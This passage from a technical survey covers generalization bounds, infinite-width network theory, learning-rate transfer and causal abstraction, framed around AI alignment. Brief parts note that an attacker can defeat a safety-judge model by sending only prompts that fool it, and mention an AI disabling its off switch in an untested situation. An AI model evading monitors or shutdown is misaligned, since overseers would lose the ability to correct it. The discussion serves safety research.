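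Researchers could test more directly whether safeguards survive by letting a small model edit the training data for its successor, letting that successor do the same, and continuing for several generations. The original model would have two harmless habits that the editors are told to preserve, one that lowers its score on the task and one that doesn't affect it. Careless copying should erode both at about the same rate. If the habit that lowers the score disappears much faster, then the models, or the process that selects them, are removing habits that hurt performance, and tiling is a practical problem even if none of the models proves anything.

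## Generalization bounds for neural networks

The theorems so far describe idealized agents, and it is hard to show that a trained network resembles one. Generalization bounds avoid this problem because they apply to real networks. A network generalizes if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a network's error on new examples. Researchers calculate this limit from the network's training error and some measure of its complexity.

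### The simplest bound

Suppose a network classifies images, and its m training examples are independent draws from some distribution. Its training error is the fraction of these that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new draw from the same distribution wrong. For a network that someone fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that training error is misleadingly low:

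Pr(test error − training error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2mt²)

But training selects a network because it does well on these particular examples, so the inequality doesn't apply directly. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, at least one will probably get ten heads, and if you pick that person out afterward, their ten heads are no evidence of skill.

The solution is to allow for every network that training might have selected. Before seeing the data, choose a code that describes each possible network as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Let L(h) be the length of network h's string. For any such code, the values of 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. Now give each network its own allowance for failure, δ · 2^(−L(h)), set e^(−2mt²) equal to it and solve for t:

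test error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The allowances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the networks at once, including the one that training selects.

With 60,000 examples and a million weights of 16 bits each, the added term is about 9.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it is true of any network. The term falls below 1 only if the network compresses to under about 173,000 bits, or about a sixth of a bit per weight. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the network has to compress to about 1,700 bits.

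It is usually easier to test the network on labelled examples kept out of training. Because the network is fixed before the test, the description length drops out of the formula. With 10,000 such examples, the formula adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate at 95% confidence. Researchers want bounds based on training data mainly because such bounds might explain why networks generalize at all. They can also help when labelled examples are too scarce to hold any back.

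### Random labels

The usual explanation for why neural networks generalize used to be that the network's design, or some technique used in training, restricts it to fairly simple functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. The random labels had no relation to the pictures, yet a network with 1.6 million weights still fit all of them. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings.

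A larger network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. Networks also fit labels to images of pure noise. With true labels, techniques meant to prevent overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, raised test accuracy by a few percentage points, but the networks generalized without them. Most networks could still fit random labels when these techniques were used.

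These results rule out explaining generalization with a bound that depends only on the network's design and the training method. Such a bound gives the same number for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least that large for true labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though its class of models isn't simple.

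Description length avoids this objection because it can depend on the labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a network that reproduces a random label for each needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits. The added term in the simple bound is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description to get a tighter bound.

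### The first informative bounds for small networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found short descriptions by working out how precisely each weight has to be set, since weights that tolerate a lot of noise need few bits to describe. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9, then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the distributions to make the bound as low as possible.

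The result is a stochastic network, which draws new weights each time it runs. A PAC-Bayes bound for such networks replaces the description length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the final distribution of weights, Q, is from a distribution P chosen without looking at the data. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was about 7,400 bits. The bound on its test error was 16.1%, and the measured error was 3.4%.

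For six network designs with up to 2.4 million weights, the upper bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while measured errors were around 3%. These bounds are loose but informative, since guessing would be wrong half the time. With random labels, the same method produced a bound of 135.2%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

However, the bounds apply only to the stochastic networks, not to the original ones, whose test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%. Most later work also proves results about a simplified version instead of the network people would want to use.

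### Can uniform convergence explain generalization?

The derivation above is an example of uniform convergence, which shows that training error is close to test error for a whole class of networks at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) question this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They first show that several well-known bounds based on the size of the weights can get worse with more data. In one experiment with handwritten digits, test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error by more than two thirds and makes the bounds more than six times as large.

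They then prove that uniform convergence fails for a simple linear classifier, a kind of model that very wide networks come to resemble under some conditions. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and a huge number that contain only random noise. The classifier computes a score for each example, and a positive score means that it is right. After training, the scores are roughly as follows:

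| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise adds 32 on training examples because the classifier's weights include a copy of each training example's noise. These copies do almost no harm on new examples, whose noise is unrelated. But if someone reverses the noise in every training example, the classifier gets them all wrong.

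The reversed dataset was exactly as likely as the original. For almost every likely dataset, a uniform convergence bound has to hold for every classifier that training might produce from any likely dataset. It therefore has to cover this classifier paired with the reversed dataset. The classifier's test error is nearly 0 but its error on the reversed dataset is 1, so the bound is close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which generalize well.

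Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new points. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

Nagarajan and Kolter don't claim that uniform convergence fails for every network, and it may still work when training explicitly penalizes complexity. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero produces a classifier with an informative bound. They suggest that compressing a network, or adding noise to it, may improve bounds for the same reason. If so, such a bound is valid for the simplified network but doesn't fully explain why the original generalizes.

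### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. The loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to 0, so researchers cap it by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

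Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first informative bounds for such models. They treated each document as one example, since the tokens within a document aren't independent. To keep the description short, they trained GPT-2 models from scratch under two restrictions. One allows only low-rank changes to the random starting weights, which are changes that two thin matrices can describe. The other expresses all the changes through a single shorter list of numbers. They then rounded the numbers to a few levels and compressed the result. For the model with 124 million weights:

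| Training | Bound (bits per token) | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The best bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, but the compressed model it covers is poor. Its measured loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. Larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

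Treating each token as an example provides far more examples, so the model can be compressed less. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used this approach to reach informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the LLaMA2 bounds are for versions with weights rounded to 2 bits each, and may not hold for the original models.

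A token-level bound also limits a different quantity, the expected loss when the training contexts stay fixed and only the next token after each is resampled. It therefore doesn't directly cover new documents.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) improved the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They evaluated it on the Pythia models, rounded to 4 bits per weight, and found that it improved with model size. In their estimate for a typical model, with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, the bound is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and uniform guessing would give about 11. The measured gap between training and test loss in such models tends to be extremely small, so most of the 1.8 nats is slack.

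The most promising recent improvement is a better way to describe the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a student model through its training data, which it generates itself:

1. The student produces a series of candidate batches of text, using a random seed that anyone decoding the description also has.
2. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one.
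3. The description records only the position of the selected batch in the series.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

When the student and teacher nearly agree, an early candidate is usually good enough, and recording its position takes few bits. The total number of bits depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has. For models trained with the usual ratio of data to size, it is about 1 bit per weight. Finzi and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the two largest terms from about 1.7 nats to about 0.6. The bound applies to the student, which is a different model from the teacher, though its loss stays close to the teacher's.

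There is also evidence that description length tracks how well a network generalizes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) estimates description length from the course of training and finds a correlation above 0.9 with the measured generalization gap on two image datasets. The paper's bound covers only a fixed, finite test set.

### Fine-tuned models and safety judges

The tightest bounds are for models that developers have adjusted only slightly. If the base model is fixed in advance, the description of the trained model has to cover only the change. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. They trained one copy by ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers. Each number took one of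 five values, so the whole change could be described in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the subject.

The bounds are on accuracy at mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They are 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Most of the gap between the bounds and the compressed model's measured accuracy comes from the added term in the simplest bound. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and 7,726 bits, that term is 7.7 points. The remaining three or so points account for randomness in the model's answers and the use of a sample of problems to estimate its accuracy.

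*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies similar methods to models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. For one such model with 8 billion weights, the change fits into 80 bits, consisting of a 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simplest bound would add only about 5 percentage points to the training error.

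Counting only the change is valid only if the base model doesn't depend on the training examples, which Lamb and colleagues list as an assumption. This assumption could easily fail, because Zhu and colleagues use public datasets and Qwen3.5-4B's pretraining data may have included some of the same problems. If it did, the proof wouldn't apply, even though the calculation would produce the same number.

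### When test cases come from somewhere else

Unlike most alignment theorems, a generalization bound has a value that anyone can calculate to see whether it is vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives two bounds for the same GPT-2 model. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound is 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing, but with 32,000 it is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. It takes much more argument to show that a theorem about expected utility maximizers doesn't apply to a particular network.

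The proof of a generalization bound assumes that new cases will come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the bound can't be used to check this. The situations that matter most for safety tend to violate the assumption. For example, a bound could have correctly guaranteed that the CoinRun agent would do well on new levels like those in its training, but not on levels with the coin in a different place.

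If no case is more than k times as likely in deployment as in training, the error in deployment is at most k times the bound, so a small shift does limited damage. For a safety judge with a bound of 5%, the limit reaches 100% when k is 20 and no longer guarantees anything. An attacker can easily push k past 20 by finding one kind of prompt that fools the judge and sending only that kind.

Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the monitored model's weights, system prompt and sampling procedure, and the distribution of users' prompts, all stay the same. If a change to any of these alters the data distribution, someone has to compute a new bound. The training sample can include attacks, but the guarantee covers future attacks only if they resemble those in the sample.

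Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on subjects they weren't trained on. The model trained on database queries had a mathematics bound 4 points below the base model's accuracy, although most other combinations showed gains. These bounds require labelled examples from the new subject, and their formula no longer includes the description length, so they are ordinary test results with a margin of error. Researchers can't get them for situations they haven't thought to sample.

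Even when the distribution stays the same, a bound on average error reveals little about rare disasters. For a network with no training errors, a sharper version of the derivation gives

test error ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million with an 80-bit change would take about 58 million labelled examples and no errors on any of them. Nayebi's corrigibility theorems require a limit on the error in every possible history, which a bound on average error cannot provide.

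Developers can partly check the assumption that deployment and training inputs come from the same distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the distributions differ and the guarantee no longer applies as it stands. If it fails, the distributions may still differ in ways the classifier missed, or in situations that haven't come up yet, such as an AI system's first real opportunity to disable its off switch.

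## Infinite-width theories of neural networks

Even a non-vacuous generalization bound only limits a network's error and doesn't describe how training produced the network. An exact description is very hard because training changes millions of weights at once, and each change affects the others. Theorists therefore often study what happens as a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, grows without limit.

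The infinite-width limit is simpler because averages over many random quantities are predictable. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple nonlinear function φ. The weights start out random, so in a very wide network each sum has many small, independent terms and is close to normally distributed. A theorist can then track a few averages instead of every weight. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) lists such limits as one of five bodies of research pointing toward such a theory.

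No real network is infinitely wide, so a theorem about the limit helps only if networks of practical width behave similarly.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which the equations of training can be solved. Let f(x) be a network's output for input x, and let yᵢ be the correct output for training example xᵢ. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one training step with a small learning rate η changes the output by about

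Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight moved slightly. K, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the same weights affect the outputs for two inputs in the same direction. Correcting an error on one input then also changes the output for the other. For example, if η = 0.1, K(x, x₁) = 2 and the output for x₁ is 0.5 too high, correcting that error lowers the output for x by 0.1.

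Normally K changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with a certain scaling, K approaches a fixed function as the width grows and stays constant during training. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Training only adjusts how much weight to give to each of a fixed set of features, though these features can be complicated functions of the input. Kernel regression, a much older method, gives the final predictions without training a network.

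The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, a smooth φ, and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for finite networks whose layers all have the same width. If the network is wide enough, its prediction for a new input is very probably within any chosen distance of the kernel's. The required width is an unspecified polynomial in the number of training examples and other quantities, so the theorem doesn't determine whether a particular network is wide enough.

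A two-layer network shows why the kernel stays constant. With n neurons and a single number x as input, its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx)

All the weights vⱼ and uⱼ start at a size of about 1. The n random terms partly cancel, so their sum is about √n, and the factor 1/√n makes the output about 1. The same factor appears in the gradient, so a training step moves each weight by only about 1/√n. Each neuron therefore changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Training makes these changes add up rather than cancel, so together the n neurons change the output by about 1.

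With 100 neurons, each weight moves by about 10% of its starting size, and with 10,000 neurons by about 1%. The features φ(uⱼx) also change by about 1/√n, so in the limit they keep their random starting values. Jacot and colleagues saw this in small experiments, where the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

### Lazy training and image tests

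*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this behaviour lazy training and argues that it comes more from the scaling than from the width. Take the model α(w² − 1), whose single weight w starts at 1. To output 1 when α = 1, w has to rise to 1.414, but a linear approximation gives 1.5. When α = 100, the exact value is 1.00499 and the linear approximation gives 1.005. The approximation is better when α is large because w hardly has to move, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance.

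Chizat and colleagues then trained two standard image classifiers lazily on CIFAR-10. They classified 61.7% and 56.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% after ordinary training. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82 to 84%. The lazy networks also classified only 61% and 55% of their training pictures correctly, so some of the gap comes from slow optimization rather than the lack of feature learning.

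Arora and colleagues avoided that problem by computing the infinite-width predictions exactly. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Some of these also had pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
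|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels are more accurate than the corresponding networks when the networks are shallow, and less accurate when they are deep. Going from 3 to 21 layers raises the accuracy of the network without pooling by about 16 percentage points but does not improve its kernel's.

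*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), a larger comparison, found that kernels beat ordinary fully connected networks but lost to convolutional ones with pooling. Preprocessing the images narrowed that gap to 1 or 2 points. The paper also found that large learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, can make a network behave differently from its kernel even at large widths. Both are common in practice.

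Similar accuracy is fairly weak evidence, since two methods can score alike for different reasons. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, examined the features directly using Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from text, so that related words get similar lists. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. Yang and Hu also proved that pretraining a network in this limit before adapting it to a new task is no better than a random start. The kernel theorem is correct, but it can't explain language models, because they depend on pretraining and the theorem describes networks that don't learn features.

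### A limit that keeps feature learning

Changing the scaling fixes this. In the two-layer network, replace 1/√n with 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n:

| | Kernel scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | η | ηn |
| Typical starting output | 1 | 1/√n |
| Movement of each weight in one step | 1/√n | 1 |
| Change in the output in one step | 1 | 1 |

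The output changes as much as before, but now the features change too, however wide the network is. Yang and Hu extended this to deeper networks with the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that every layer changes as much as it can while the numbers stay bounded.

They also considered all scalings in which the multipliers, starting weights and learning rate are powers of the width. They proved that if the outputs neither blow up nor stay frozen, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem assumes particular smooth choices of φ and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. On Word2Vec, the infinite feature-learning network beat both the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider.

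By this classification, the standard scaling, which is the default in most software, has a kernel limit because its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable. Yet ordinary networks do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because they have finite width and use larger steps than the analysis allows. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate in practice shrinks much more slowly with width than the theory predicts, and that all hidden layers keep learning features. This holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, but not for squared error. With cross-entropy, the outputs can grow very large without making the gradient at the output large. The prediction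 that wide standard networks stop learning features therefore depends on the choice of loss.

### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

Developers have to choose a learning rate before training, and trying many on a large model takes too much compute. The best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192, but with μP it hardly changed.

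The paper explains this with a simpler problem. Suppose someone has to choose a multiplier c for a sum of n random terms. The size of the sum grows like √n, so if c = 0.1 is best for 100 terms, c should be about 0.01 for 10,000. But if they tune α = c√n instead, the best value is 1 in both cases. μP is meant to do the same for learning rates. If performance as a function of the learning rate approaches a fixed curve as the network widens, the best rate should also approach a fixed value.

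In the largest test, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on other tests as a published model twice its size. However, other differences may have affected the comparison with the baseline, which mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, and lower numerical precision.

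A translation experiment was better controlled. Tuning a quarter-width model and copying its settings to the full model gave a median score of 35.33 over 25 repeats, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly with the same computing budget. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

Learning rate transfer worked in practice before anyone had proved that it should. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports that earlier arguments for networks with several layers were only heuristic. Its own proof covers linear networks, which have no nonlinearity φ, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) points out. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a width where the small model is still much worse than the large one. Otherwise there would be no reason to train the large one. *Understanding the Mechanisms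 of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) shows that convergence alone doesn't guarantee useful transfer, and conjectures that it depends on some simple structure in how networks train. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) proves that useful transfer occurs under certain conditions, but also gives an example in which the best rate converges without this benefit.

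Recent experiments suggest that μP often works for reasons other than the one its designers gave. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) found that under AdamW, a common training algorithm, nearly all of μP's advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Raising that one rate in an otherwise standard network had much the same effect. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), other studies find that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls the reasoning behind μP "a heuristic without guarantees".

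Changes to a network's design can also stop learning rates from transferring. *GQA-μP* (2026) reports that ordinary μP fails for grouped query attention, which shares some computations to save memory, even though the network passes the usual check that its layers update at the right rate. A new scaling rule for this design detects the failure. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that learning rates did not transfer in a normalized version of the transformer, the standard language-model design, until the researchers changed the scaling. Researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer between networks of different depths.

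### Estimating rare failures in random networks

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, uses wide networks for a different purpose. A developer may want to know how often a model would do something catastrophic. The center's *Competing with sampling* explains that running the model on random inputs is an extremely slow way to find out.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP (a plain fully connected network) from its weights, without running it. The algorithm starts with normally distributed inputs and approximates the distribution of the neurons' outputs layer by layer. In a wide random network these distributions are nearly normal, so the algorithm needs only the means, the covariances and a few higher-order corrections.

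For a fixed number of layers and polynomial φ, the algorithm provably takes time proportional to n/ε² for a typical error of ε, while sampling takes n²/ε². The theorem requires ε to be no larger than about 1/n. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. With about as much computation as drawing N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often ran slower than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized the code.

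The theorem applies only to untrained networks, in which every weight is an independent random draw. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges this and compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The much harder inductive step would update the estimate after each training step. Training can make particular higher-order corrections important, so the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. The problem would probably be easier if training were lazy, meaning that the neurons' outputs stayed close to their random starting distributions, but useful networks learn features. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the method would have to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT.

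*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also studies untrained networks. It shows that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when φ is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The paper proposes such networks as a test case for one of the Center's conjectures about the limits of interpretability.

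Researchers learned within about two years how far the kernel theorem applies to real networks, because the infinite-width limit implies values for quantities they could measure in finite networks, such as how far the features move and how accurate the network is. The Center's method also produces testable estimates. Researchers could save copies of a small network throughout its training, run the algorithm on each copy and compare its estimates with those from sampling. The point at which the algorithm loses its advantage would show how much a network can be trained before the assumption of random weights is no longer accurate enough.

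## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network implements an abstract model

Infinite-width theories predict how much a network's features move during training, but not which algorithm the trained network uses. The theorems about shutdown and power-seeking concern agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the results they prefer. A network could behave like such an agent in every test without choosing its actions that way, then behave differently in an untested situation. Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network's internal computation to implement a simpler model, and researchers can test by experiment whether a network meets that definition.

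### Swapping a number inside a network

Suppose a network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Someone suspects that it adds x and y first and then adds z. They can't tell from the outputs, because every order of addition gives the same sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead tests this kind of hypothesis by changing the network's internal state partway through the calculation.

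In their example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the suspected algorithm, the intermediate sum x + y is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 and finishing the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the same swap in the network by copying the state of the neurons that supposedly hold x + y from the source run into the base run. They then let the network finish and check whether it outputs 12.

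Two tiny networks each compute x + y + z by adding the values of two neurons. The neurons hold x + y and z in the first network, and x and y + z in the second.

| Neuron swapped | Output after the swap | Agreement with the algorithm over all pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, in the first network | 9 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| x, in the second network | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10% |
| y + z, in the second network | 1 + 11 = 12 | 6.7% |

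The last swap gives the right answer by luck, so a single swap proves little. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

An algorithm may be only partly faithful to a real network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) starts from this problem and runs this kind of test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as the model adds three numbers from 1 to 10. The candidate algorithms include one for each pair of numbers that the model might add first.

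### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the current general statement of the theory. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from the others. An intervention replaces some of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at 9. A neural network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. Call the network L and the algorithm H. The definition needs a map τ from states of L to values of H's variables, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. H is then an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

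τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction also requires that each of H's variables have its own group of neurons, that the groups not overlap, and that τ not depend on any leftover neurons.

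For a network this small, the claim is a theorem that a proof checker could confirm, either by algebra or by trying all million pairs of inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a sample. The accuracy is an average, though some versions of the theory use the largest error instead.

Trained networks rarely keep a concept in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two bits along axes tilted by 20°. Each neuron mixes both bits, so swapping one neuron's value changes both, while swapping the value along one tilted axis changes only one. The theory therefore allows a reversible translation of the network's state before the search for separate variables.

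### Learning the map

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a layer with thousands of neurons correspond to the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds these directions by gradient descent. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of the layer's state so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

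Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an improved version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The prompt told Alpaca to answer yes only if an amount of money was between two given prices, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which would answer every question correctly:

| What the algorithm works out first | Best interchange intervention accuracy |
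|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 70% |
| The price range as a single unit | 72% |

A random rotation scores about 50% for the two algorithms that check the boundaries and about 60% for the others, so the difference between the two groups is larger when measured against this baseline. The accuracy can exceed 85% because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than its own. A map trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy fell by only a few points when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instructions or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

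The same search on an untrained model of the same size reached up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer, and dropped to 0% in all the checks with changed prompts. This is good evidence that Alpaca does something like checking the boundaries, at least on this one task.

### With a free enough map, everything matches

The rotation in Alpaca had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, the test is worthless. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

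- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A version of the adding example shows why this works. Suppose a network adds all three numbers in one step, but its middle layer still contains enough information to identify the input. Let the map describe each state of that layer by two items, the value of x + y and the complete input. In a normal run the two items are always consistent. After the swap, they are 9 and (1, 2, 3), a combination that no input produces. The map's designer can therefore assign that combination to any unused state, and picks one that makes the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that some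 states lead to 12. The map now contains the answer to every possible swap, so the network's agreement with the abstract model is not evidence of how the network adds.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely meet the second if their weights and states are exact real numbers. The third seems to hold in practice. Because of the fifth, the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, though their experiments include such networks.

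One task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm first works out whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. The Pythia language models tested had 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learn this task. But with a flexible map, untrained models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. On a task about whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, a small untrained network reached more than 80% on the same measure.

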